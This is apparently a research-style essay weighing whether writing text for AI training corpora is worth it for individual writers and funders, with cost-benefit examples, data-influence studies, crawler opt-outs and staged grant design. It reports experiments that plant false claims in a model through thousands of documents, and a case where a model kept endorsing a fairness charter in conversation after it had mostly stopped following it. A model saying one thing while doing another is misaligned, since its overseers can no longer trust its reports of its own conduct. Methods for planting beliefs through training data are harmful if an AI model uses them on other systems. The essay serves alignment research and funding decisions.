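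The value at stake therefore helps us decide whether to spend at all, but not which kind of spending is better. Suppose, for illustration, that one full dose of good text cut the risk of extinction by one in 10,000. If we value the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each, that reduction would be worth $340 billion. The $10,000 corpus, after all its discounts, would be worth $4.5 million, or 450 times its cost. The $150,000 research year would be worth $3.4 billion, or more than 22,000 times its cost. The corpus would easily pass a cost-benefit test, but the research year would produce about fifty times as much value per dollar.

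The same reasoning extends beyond AI. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) is a forum post summarising Jones's paper. A commenter on it pointed out that some health charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life used to justify the spending on AI. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, and replied that Jones was addressing governments in their usual terms rather than ranking causes for donors.

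A large stake could still change the ranking indirectly by attracting funding. If governments began to spend close to $310 billion a year, the best researchers and projects would soon have all the money they could use, and an additional year of research would achieve less. In the worked example, a $20,000 dataset with a 10% chance of adoption would become as cost-effective as research if the chance of research success fell from 1% to 0.75%.

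## Deciding as an individual writer

Writers mainly spend time, most of which can't be converted into a research grant. Someone with something to say to people should usually write it, then spend a little longer making sure AI companies can collect it. Giving up research to write for models is much harder to justify.

### What Gwern and Cowen promise

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that people who don't write online are erasing their values and preferences from future models. He would pay to have his website included in training corpora, and he posts his code with long explanations so that models get better at the kind of work he does. In the *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he compares writing to voting on the character of future AI, with tokens as the votes. Most people outside the leading companies have few other ways to affect it, and he thinks their influence "rounds off to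 0".

Tyler Cowen (2025), in *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, advises anyone who posts online to treat AIs as part of the audience, partly to teach them. Cowen uses chatbots at least ten times as often as Google, so he expects that a writer who persuades them even slightly will reach many people. He guesses that AIs may favour writers who treat them as important, much as scholars cite those who cite them. He also hopes for intellectual immortality. Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025) quotes an account of Cowen's blog posts about being four to seven years old, which he wrote so that AIs could produce a good biography of him.

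Most of these benefits go to the writer, but two of the claims concern alignment. One is that an AI which learns values from text will ignore values nobody has written down. The other is that early text can change how AI develops, because later models will train on text that earlier models generate.

The first claim is reasonable where the record really is missing. The second depends on whether influence compounds or fades as AIs improve. The American Scholar quotes an alignment researcher, Adam Scholl, who finds the amount of influence "rather uninspiring" if smarter AIs rely less on human ideas. Even if influence compounds, models would carry forward everyone else's text along with the essay, so something would still have to single the essay out.

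Gwern reports that current models have a "Gwern" mentor persona, which tends to appear when a conversation turns to the models themselves. But he has published widely read essays for about two decades, and he was one of the few people asking what it is like to be a language model when GPT-3 appeared, so a new blogger can't expect the same result. The fact that people can summon a persona also isn't evidence that models behave better.

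In *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, Sean Goedecke keeps only Cowen's aim of spreading ideas. He calls it pointless to write to shape the personality of future AIs. He expects that if it did work, companies would take control of the process. Anthropic has since done so with its own documents.

### What an hour costs

A funder can easily move $1,000 from stories to research, but a writer's hours are less flexible. The relevant comparison for an essay is therefore whatever that particular writer would otherwise have done with the time.

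Suppose an alignment researcher, whose work costs $80 an hour, can write a good essay in five hours. Writing it displaces $400 of research. A novelist needs ten hours for the same essay but is only a tenth as productive at research, so she gives up $80 of research. She could also spend those ten hours on paid editing at $25 an hour and donate the $250. Editing is the more valuable alternative, so the essay costs her $250, which is less than the researcher's $400. The novelist therefore has a comparative advantage in writing the essay, even though it takes her twice as long.

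This shows who should write the essay if anyone does, but not that the essay is worth writing, because a novelist's skill has other uses. She could explain AI policy to voters, or write scenarios that researchers can reuse to test how each new model behaves.

Many people can't earn money from an extra hour on a Sunday evening, so if they enjoy writing, they give up almost nothing by spending the hour on it. Gwern's rule for his own time suits them well. He tries to take on only work that he would enjoy whatever AI can do, that needs a human's judgement, or that records something unwritten.

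An essay for people is useful even if no model learns from it, and reaching people and reaching models help each other. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era* argues that Cowen influences models because so many people cite and debate him, and that his own writing is a small part of the text about his ideas that models train on. Goedecke agrees that models train on far more discussion of a famous post than text from the post itself. Convincing people is therefore probably also the best way to make an idea well represented in training data.

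The same Daily Nous article quotes the philosopher Craig Warmke, who finds it hard to understand academics who would prefer a $100 cheque to influence over widely used models. The cheque may do more for alignment if it is donated to research. On the worked example's figures, a $100 donation does about 250,000 times as much good as one 4,000-token essay on a crowded subject.

### Two writers

A livestock vet has written a 3,000-word essay for farmers on what an automated milking system should do when a cow walks as if in pain but still gives plenty of milk. The vet's website blocks AI crawlers and keeps the essay behind a paywall. She can spend one more hour, worth $50, removing the block and posting a plain copy outside the paywall.

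In the worked example, $15 million of research produces the benefit of a full dose, so her hour has to produce 1/300,000 of a dose to match that. If her hour raises the chance that a company trains on the essay from zero to one in ten, and the other discounts stay at a tenth each, the essay falls short by a factor of 125,000 when counted as general good text.

But few people have written about her question. Suppose only 200 documents cover it, the model treats it as a separate subject, and 90% of the effect would not have happened without her. Her hour then breaks even if the question matters at least 1/120 as much as AI conduct in general. She would accept that if she thought the treatment of farmed animals mattered a tenth as much as everything else, and that hers was one of a dozen equally important questions within it. The benefit to human readers is less speculative. If the free copy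 attracts 625 more readers for 12 minutes each, the hour matches a good video channel in minutes of attention per dollar, before any adjustment for quality.

The second writer is an alignment researcher who would stop her research for a month to write for models. She finishes sixteen essays at ten hours each, or 64,000 tokens in total. The month costs $12,500, and the research she gives up is worth 1/1,200 of a dose. If her essays are valued as general good text, they fall short of the value of that research by a factor of about two million.

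If all sixteen documents address one question that 200 existing documents already address, they break even when that question is worth about a seventh as much as good conduct in general. Spreading them over sixteen neglected questions doesn't help, because each question would have to be worth about an eighth as much as good conduct in general, and the sixteen together can't be worth twice as much as the whole they are part of.

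Spending the month writing looks better if her research is unusually unlikely to succeed. If its chance of success were ten times lower, the required value of the single question would fall to about 1/70. Even then, she could spend a day putting her existing findings on a plain web page, at a cost of about $640, and keep the rest of the month for research.

### Subject

In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, Gwern advises writers to avoid news, politics and facts that are easy to document. He recommends recording failed attempts, practical knowledge that experts take for granted, and preferences that would surprise people. His ideal text describes building a fence, including which materials broke and how the neighbours came to help, and is written in an African language with almost no presence online. He admits that better models may soon make most of his advice moot.

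To help with alignment, a writer needs to find a gap in existing writing where better information would change what a well-meaning AI does. A neglected subject doesn't necessarily offer one. The account of the fence, for example, may teach a model a lot about fences without helping with alignment.

A writer can look for such a gap by asking several chatbots the question with web search turned off. If they already make the essay's main points, the subject is well covered or the models can work out the answer themselves. If they give bad advice, such as telling the vet to ignore a lame cow until her milk yield falls, the vet has something to add.

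A lone writer is unlikely to overturn a view that appears throughout the training corpus. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false claims, a claim typically took hold only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and the least plausible claims needed more. A true claim about a neglected subject has less to overcome and may need fewer documents, but one document is still very few.

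### Form

Stories did worse than direct statements in the small-model experiments. Gwern's explanation is that a model trained on *Harry Potter* learns that its facts hold only inside the novels, so chatbots don't offer its magic as practical advice. Anthropic's success with stories shows that they can work, but Anthropic controlled the rest of the training. An outside writer lacks that control and does better to state a conclusion, give the reasons and work through a case.

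Gwern also suggests labelling a wrong answer as wrong before quoting it, because a model processes text in order and will otherwise learn to predict the mistake first. He adds that long quotations may trigger the filters that remove duplicates. He warns against fake reports from the future about well-behaved AIs, since models are good at recognising them as fiction.

The most detailed evidence on wording comes from CaML's *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026), which used 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals. The passages in each pair share a topic and differ in one of ten features. In one pair on moral vocabulary, the first passage calls freeing animals from ventilation shafts a moral duty, while the second calls it a protocol.

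For each feature, they trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it. They did the same with Mistral 7B, which is about seven times larger, and repeated everything five times.

They then gave every copy 50 questions, each with two ready-made answers. One answer sided with the animals. The other acknowledged the animals' welfare but reached a different conclusion in nearly the same vocabulary, so a copy couldn't do well just by having learned the words. The score measures how much more probable the model finds the first answer:

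score = average log-probability per token of the favourable answer − average log-probability per token of the other

The table gives the score with each feature minus the score without it. An asterisk marks a difference that could be chance.

| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013* |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043* |
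| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039* |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003* | No significant effect |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

These differences do not show how the copies compare with the original models. Before any of this training, both models preferred the favourable answer on 48 of the 50 questions, and Llama's score was 0.774. Training on confident passages lowered it to 0.688, and training on uncertain ones lowered it to 0.496. Confidence therefore had the largest effect of any feature because confident passages lowered Llama's score less than uncertain ones did. Only moral vocabulary, evaluative claims and severe harm raised Llama above its starting score. Mistral mostly stayed at or slightly above its starting score of 0.594,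 and only moral vocabulary raised it by much, to 0.753.

Brazilek and Dunn think that training on any small, narrow set tends to erode a broad disposition. Each set they used was only about 3,500 tokens, less than one essay, but it was all the text in that round of training. An essay among trillions of tokens can't do that kind of damage, but a small dataset prepared for a company can, so whoever prepares one should compare the trained model with the original as well as with a model trained on worse text.

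They advise writers to assert a position rather than describe a scene. The evidence for moral vocabulary is fairly consistent, but certainty had almost no effect on the larger model. Hedging still had a clear effect on that model, although some of the hedged passages are nearly interchangeable with the uncertain ones, which suggests that the results depend on small details of the examples. The study also scored prewritten answers, using models that had not yet been trained as assistants.

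A writer can follow the advice as far as honesty allows. The vet can write that lameness hurts cows, because she knows it does, but if she removed a doubt she really has, she would give readers false certainty. She should also keep the details of what she saw and then say what follows from them. Goedecke wouldn't change his style for AIs if that put off human readers, and for most essays that is the right priority.

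### Place and permissions

Wikipedia is a good place for facts that already have a published source. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits by volunteers who add sourced information on animal welfare to pages about restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. They trained a small model on 118 passages from these edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages, then estimated each passage's influence on how well the model predicted 80 queries about animal welfare. In each of five runs, the ten most influential passages all came from the edits. For other queries about the same companies and people, only four to six of the top ten came from the edits, which is about what chance would produce. Passages with dated commitments and named organisations tended to rank highest.

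The random passages weren't about animals, so any text on animal welfare might have had the same effect. Brazilek and colleagues also argue that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a leading company's model. They base this on the sizes of the corpora, but the edits were half of the passages in the training that produced the effect. The result is good evidence that a model learns a subject from such edits, but weak evidence that a few volunteers can change a leading model's values.

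A writer's site may be closed to crawlers without the writer knowing. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries. On platforms that opt customers out of AI training by default, 60% to 95% of sites carry the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% where owners have to switch it on. One shop platform, Shoptet, seems to have added the opt-out to most of its customers' sites in a single update in August or September 2026.

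*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 9.5% of the sites it examined block Common Crawl's crawler. A new block can also remove old work from training data. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open model, describes how the model's developers found sites that block AI crawlers and removed them from every earlier crawl back to 2013.

The vet should check whether her site's robots.txt file blocks crawlers such as Common Crawl's CCBot and OpenAI's GPTBot. She should also check the settings at her hosting company and at any service that handles her traffic, such as Cloudflare, because Lawenda notes that a block there doesn't appear in the file. Allowing crawlers may also help people find the site. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare says small sites must choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find.

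### Checking for influence

A writer can ask a chatbot about the essay's subject and check whether its answer includes the argument. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that ChatGPT sometimes answers his questions by referring him to his own posts. A distinctive term makes influence easier to trace. When Goedecke asked GPT-5 about the coordination work that holds teams together, it immediately used the term "glue work", which the engineer Tanya Reilly had popularised.

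The writer should turn off web search and leave their name and any special wording out of the question. A model whose training ended before the essay appeared is a useful comparison, because it may already produce the argument based on someone else's writing.

A model can know an argument without acting on it. Slocum and colleagues found that using a wider variety of documents made little difference to whether a model stated a claim when asked directly, but made it much more likely to apply the claim to indirectly related problems. Direct questions are therefore a poor test of how deeply a model has absorbed an idea. In Baines and colleagues' experiment on trading voyages, the model kept endorsing the fairness charter in conversation after it had mostly stopped following it.

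A better test is a practical task. The vet could ask a model to write the alarm rules for a milking system, without mentioning welfare, and check whether a lame cow would trigger an alarm. If a newer model includes such a rule more often than an older one, its behavior on her question has improved. She still won't know why, because the company changed many other things between the two models, and other vets may have written about lameness too. Only the company could train a second copy without her essay, and even then the effect of one essay would almost certainly be too small to detect. If a farmer writes to say that he has changed his alarm settings, that is much better evidence that the essay did some good.

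## Deciding as a funder

One essay makes almost no difference in a training corpus. A funder with $10,000 to several million dollars can buy enough text to make a difference, but AI companies can also write such text themselves. For most funders, the best grant in this field is an experiment whose results could change what the funder or an AI company does next.

### What a larger budget changes

At the worked example's price of $5 per million tokens, $750,000 buys 150 billion tokens, enough for a full dose (1%) in a 15-trillion-token corpus. Buying in bulk removes the risk that the text is too sparse for a model to learn anything from it, but it doesn't improve the effect per dollar, and a filter can still discard all of the text.

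Supplying a dataset directly changes the calculation much more. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, 500 million tokens were enough for late training, and that many would cost $2,500 at the same price. A funder can then spend nearly all of a larger grant on tests and on getting a company to use the documents.

Paying for adoption mostly means paying people to do work that company staff have no time for, such as removing duplicates, running a first trial on an open model and answering objections. A funder can also support "partial insiders", which *Let's have more partial insiders* defines as people who don't work for an AI company but have some of an employee's access, perhaps to a model's weights or its pretraining data. Someone who can see the training data could check whether the company already has similar documents before the funder pays for more.

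The same spending also makes companies more likely to replace the funded writing with their own. Once a trial shows that a certain kind of document works, a company can generate its own version for a few thousand dollars and tailor it to its model. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a team that already works on pretraining and midtraining interventions to make later alignment easier. Geodesic Research reports that leading companies now use such techniques in production.

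### Five grants of $200,000

In the worked example, a year of research costs $150,000 and has a 1% chance of producing an adopted method worth one full dose. The expected value of $200,000 of research is therefore 1/75 of a dose, and the other grants have to be worth more than that to be better choices.

| Grant | What $200,000 buys | What must be true for it to win |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the open web | 40 billion tokens, 27% of a full dose | More than 5% of the effect remains after filtering, later training and replacement |
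| Dataset offered to companies | Documents, repeated trials and months of engagement | A company that would write almost nothing similar has more than a 15% chance of using it |
| Experiment on whether such text works | About three full training runs or 30 midtraining runs, before pay | The result has a good enough chance of moving a much larger sum |
| Technical research | 16 months of work | It has about a 1% chance per year of an adopted method, and the conditions above fail |
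| Policy work at the Bores campaign's launch-day price | A cut in existential risk of about 1 in 210,000 | A full dose of good text would cut that risk by less than 1 in 2,800 |

The open-web grant looks weakest. It needs to keep 5% of the effect, but the illustrative discounts leave 0.1%. To reach 5%, the chance of inclusion, the share that survives and the share that nobody else would have produced would each have to be about 0.37 instead of 0.1.

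The dataset's value depends heavily on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have achieved nine tenths of the benefit by itself, and a tenth of the effect survives later training, an adopted dataset is worth 1/100 of a dose. A $200,000 grant is then a worse use of money than research, even if adoption is certain. If the company would have written almost nothing similar, the adopted dataset is worth nine times as much, and a 15% chance of use is enough for the grant to compete with research. A funder should therefore look for subjects or developers that the existing programmes miss.

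A technical grant can be as replaceable as a dataset, because AI agents can now search cheaply for ways to fix known faults. The policy row depends on one forecaster's guess about a single candidate and on how much a given amount of good text reduces existential risk, which nobody knows. Donations are legally limited, so the price is only a guide to similar opportunities.

### When an experiment pays for itself

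An experiment is worth its cost if the result moves enough money from worse uses to better ones. If a dollar of the funder's usual research grants counts as 1, then:

break-even probability = cost of experiment ÷ (money redirected × gain per redirected dollar)

Suppose a $200,000 experiment might redirect $5 million. If the money would otherwise go to worthless datasets and moves to ordinary research, each dollar moved gains a dollar's worth of research, and the experiment breaks even at a 4% chance of causing the move. If the datasets are half as good as research, each dollar gains half as much, and the chance has to be 8%. If each dollar gains only a tenth as much, the chance has to be 40%.

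GiveWell routinely makes this kind of calculation. Brown, in *How does research affect philanthropy?*, values a $2 million study that could influence $100 million over ten years. A favourable result would move the money from programmes 10 times as good as giving poor people cash to a programme 11 times as good. This is a 10% gain, so by the formula above the study needs a 20% chance of a favourable result to be worth funding. Brown assumes 30% and, after discounting later years, estimates that the study is 12 times as good as cash, slightly better than the programme it tests.

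Negative results can pay as well. GiveWell put $250,000 towards a trial of No Lean Season, a programme that encouraged seasonal migration, and the estimated cost-effectiveness roughly halved. Without the trial, GiveWell would probably have given the programme $5 million a year. If that money went to programmes as good as this one had seemed, the trial gained the equivalent of $2.5 million a year, ten times GiveWell's contribution. (Other funders paid part of the trial's cost.)

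GiveWell already had the money available, though. Few funders have $5 million that they would spend on writing for AI or withhold depending on one result. The applicant should identify the specific funds, and the person who controls them should say in advance what result would change whether they are spent.

Another team may also answer the question soon. *A model estimating the value of research influencing funders* multiplies the yearly benefit of redirected money by the number of years for which the research gets credit. If the $5 million is $1 million a year for five years, and another team would have published the same finding a year later, the experiment has redirected only $1 million, and the 4% threshold rises to 20%. Even one year of credit may be too much, because OpenAI, Anthropic and independent teams all published large tests of this kind between March and September 2026.

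The experiment can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the funder plans to spend the $5 million on research, and thinks datasets have a 20% chance of being twice as good per dollar as research and an 80% chance of being a tenth as good. On average, datasets are then 0.48 times as good as research, so without new evidence the funder would keep the money in research. A perfect experiment would be worth $1 million, because it would give the funder a 20% chance of gaining the equivalent of another $5 million of research.

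A realistic experiment might recognise good datasets 70% of the time and wrongly approve bad ones 10% of the time. The correct approvals gain $700,000 on average and the wrong ones lose $360,000, which leaves $340,000, more than the experiment's $200,000 cost. But if it wrongly approves 20% of bad datasets, datasets are worth only 0.99 per dollar on average even after a favourable result. The funder should then keep the money in research whatever the result, so the $200,000 is wasted. Tests that closely resemble the training documents are likely to produce wrong approvals.

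### Experiments worth paying for

**Ordinary web text in realistic amounts.** Nobody has shown what effect a few thousand real essays have when scattered through a training corpus, which is the case that matters for the open-web route.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* offers a suitable base, a sample of 500 billion tokens in about 500 million documents from an open training mixture. Fifteen essays would make up the same share of that sample as 1,000 essays would of DeepSeek's corpus, but no test would detect the effect of so few. A better design would start with a dose of 1%, where an effect should be visible, then reduce it to 0.1% and 0.01%. The smallest dose is 50 million tokens, or 12,500 essays, which the archives of a few large blogging sites could supply. Three runs on the scale of those by Tice and colleagues would cost $165,000 to $213,000, and their published models could serve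 as the baseline.

A funder with $10,000 could start by paying a team to run an open model's published filters over a few thousand human essays and generated stories and count how many pass. This would take a few weeks and replace part of the guess about P with a measurement.

**Tests after full post-training.** Geodesic Research has begun training large open models on various alignment documents and conversations, then training them as agents with reinforcement learning. It mostly uses a 120-billion-parameter model that it considers about as capable as o4-mini, which is similar to the model OpenAI tested. A funder should find out what this work will cover before paying someone to repeat it.

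These tests need to include behavior that later training never demonstrates. Baines and colleagues invented a version of Python with eight unusual rules and trained models on documents describing all of them. They then trained the models on worked examples that used only four. As this second round of training went on, models of every size got better at those four rules and followed the other four less often. A test limited to the demonstrated rules would have shown only the improvement.

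OpenAI chose midtraining partly because companies see it as less risky and so are more likely to adopt it, but it suggests that the effects of text added earlier might last better through reinforcement learning. Companies have given Geodesic Research similar advice about which stage is practical. Donors could learn whether a supplied dataset works at the stage where a company might accept it from an experiment that compared adding the same documents early and late in training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. If only the effects of early text last, companies are much less likely to adopt the dataset.

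Most of the published comparisons rest on one training run per condition. Funding repeats of a key comparison would be unexciting but quite possibly a very good grant. A midtraining run on a small model costs $5,000 to $6,400, so repeating a comparison three times, including the control, costs $30,000 to $38,400.

### Why few researchers don't prove high value

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on AI stories in training data, which makes the field look nearly empty. It estimates 10 to 50 people on making models forget dangerous knowledge, and more than 500 on what it calls iterative alignment, which covers most of the companies' ordinary work on model behaviour. The review's compilers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They also listed the experiment by Tice and colleagues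 under iterative alignment, so the low figure depends partly on how they divided the categories.

The field has grown since. Geodesic Research had three researchers when it applied for bridge funding. It then announced two more technical staff and openings for another four, which would make nine. OpenAI's test has nine authors, Anthropic's account of training Claude on documents and stories has eleven, and the study by Baines and colleagues has six. If those 26 people spent a quarter to half of their time on the subject, they add the equivalent of 7 to 13 full-time researchers. With Geodesic's nine and CaML's two or three, the total is roughly 20, and higher if the companies' teams are larger than their author lists.

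A common assumption is that the value of adding a researcher to a field is inversely proportional to the number already there. One more person in a field of 20 would then add 25 times as much as one more in a field of 500, if the two fields are equally important and tractable. *Against neglectedness* warns against taking such diminishing returns for granted. They follow if people tackle the best problems first, but early researchers often don't know which problems those are.

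Returns per dollar can increase at first as a grant gets larger. A quarter of a training run produces no result, so a $15,000 grant towards a $60,000 run is worthless unless someone pays the rest.

A field can also be small because informed people looked at it and decided against it. If other funders share a donor's values and know as much, they will already have funded the work that does the most good, and the fields they left empty will tend to be the worst ones. O'Brien, who worked on the experiments by Tice and colleagues, thinks self-fulfilling misalignment is real but that it is unclear whether it is the most pressing risk. The field's small size alone doesn't give an outsider reason to be more confident than O'Brien.

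Large funders have looked at writing for future AI. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports Geodesic Research and helped pay for the study by Baines and colleagues. It has also given $160 million to Resolution, an alignment organisation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. These funders could easily afford a trillion tokens of friendly stories, but the grants they have announced in this area pay for experiments.

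Neglect is better evidence of a good opportunity when the donor knows why others stay away and the reason is unrelated to whether the work will succeed. Few funders care about digital minds, so a donor who does may well find good opportunities that others skipped. A dataset that several companies examined and declined is also neglected, but this should worry the donor because the companies may have doubted it would work.

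Headcount also excludes work done by AI agents. An agent that tries fifty training datasets in 60 hours uses up the easy gains just as human researchers would.

### Questions for an applicant

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had shortlisted applicants to its alignment fund work with its staff on their theory of change, plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects got money. A small funder can't run such a process, but it can ask applicants for any reviews they received from one. It can also ask:

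- Who at which company has read a sample of the documents, and what did they object to?
- What will that company probably write for itself in the next year?
- Which of your tests look nothing like your documents, and did you fix them before generating the text?
- What happens to the effect if 2% of the later training examples reward the opposite behaviour?
- Do the documents make false claims about the world, and do you label them as synthetic?
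- What result would make you stop?

CaML answered the last question unusually well in its first application. It conceded that if values learned from documents were no more robust than values learned by fine-tuning, companies indifferent to animals would have little reason to use its data. Brazilek and Tidmarsh later published evidence from a small model suggesting that they are no more robust. CaML also reported in the application that several employees of leading companies saw the lack of tests as the greatest obstacle to making models more compassionate, which is a reason to fund tests first.

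Geodesic Research named two likely ways its work could fail. The results might not hold in larger models and more realistic tests, or companies might never use them. OpenAI's test soon provided evidence of the first problem. Geodesic has since moved from full pretraining to midtraining larger models, and made resistance to reinforcement learning its main question. A grantee that changes its plans after bad results is a better choice for a funder than one that asks for more tokens.

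### Paying in stages

A $200,000 dataset grant doesn't have to arrive all at once. The amounts and thresholds below are illustrative.

| Payment | Work | Condition for the next payment |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Tests and 1,000 sample documents | Two researchers at a company have read the sample and would consider a trial |
| $40,000 | Three midtraining runs with the documents and three with unrelated text | A gain of at least five points on tests unlike the documents |
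| $70,000 | Reinforcement learning, with and without conflicting examples | At least half of the gain remains |
| $80,000 | Packaging, and staff time to support a company's trial | The company reports the result, good or bad |

If each of the first three conditions has a 50% chance of being met, the expected cost is $57,500, and the funder pays the full $200,000 one time in eight. Suppose a dataset that meets all three has a 50% chance of being adopted by a company that would have written almost nothing similar. With the worked example's tenfold loss in later training, the staged grant is then worth about 1.5 times as much per dollar as research. If the company would have achieved nine tenths of the benefit by itself, the grant is worth about a sixth as much per dollar as research. The funder should therefore use the first stage to find out how much of the benefit the company would achieve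 without the grant.

Progress reports that count documents are a bad sign. Documents cost less than a cent each, so a grantee can always produce more, whether or not the documents change a model.

Good scores on familiar tests can mislead a funder for longer, as the two-option questions in OpenAI's test would have if they had been the only ones used. A funder should ask to see every test the grantee ran, including any it left out of the report.

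The clearest sign of failure is that no company wants the data. Busy staff may need several months to reply, but if a year passes without a trial, the funder should stop paying for text. The funder could still spend the remaining money on publishing the tests and the negative results, which other groups can use.

### Room in a portfolio

A donor who cares about total benefit should put each dollar where it does the most good, and has no need to diversify as investors do to avoid ruin. Good Ventures describes a common bar for this purpose, under which a grant has to return a little over 2,000 times its cost, measured in units equal to the benefit of giving one dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year. A funder should likewise compare a grant for writing with the weakest grant they would otherwise make, since that is the one it would displace.

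A small allocation can pass that test when it buys information. Brown puts GiveWell's spending on research and evaluation at 10–20% of the funding it directs. In 2025 GiveWell made 18 grants, worth about $39 million, to improve later decisions, according to *Podcast Episode 26*. Writing for AI should get a much smaller share of most AI safety budgets, because less money depends on the result. If a funder would never put more than $500,000 into the field, a $200,000 experiment needs at least a 40% chance of redirecting all of it to justify its cost, even if each redirected dollar gains a dollar's worth of value. Such a funder should buy a $30,000 test instead or share the cost with others.

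A funder with $2 million a year could reasonably spend 2–5% of it ($40,000 to $100,000) on writing for future AI. That pays for a repeated midtraining comparison or the first two stages of a dataset grant. A larger share makes sense for a funder who mainly cares about a subject that companies ignore, or who has a firm offer from a company to run a trial.

Even a small allocation is a mistake if it pays for bulk text on the open web, or if the money would otherwise keep a good research team together. It is also a mistake if the funder can't afford the next stage and nobody else has agreed to pay for it.

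The timing of a grant can matter more than its size. Geodesic Research credits early money from a small fund, the AGI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with letting it hire two people and secure longer-term funding. It requested $450,000 in bridge funding to cover six months of pay, when it already had about $500,000 worth of donated computing and called staffing its bottleneck. Coefficient Giving has since funded Geodesic, so another donor's dollar may only replace one that Coefficient Giving would have given. It would help anyone considering a grant to Geodesic now to know which work Coefficient Giving declined to fund, and why.
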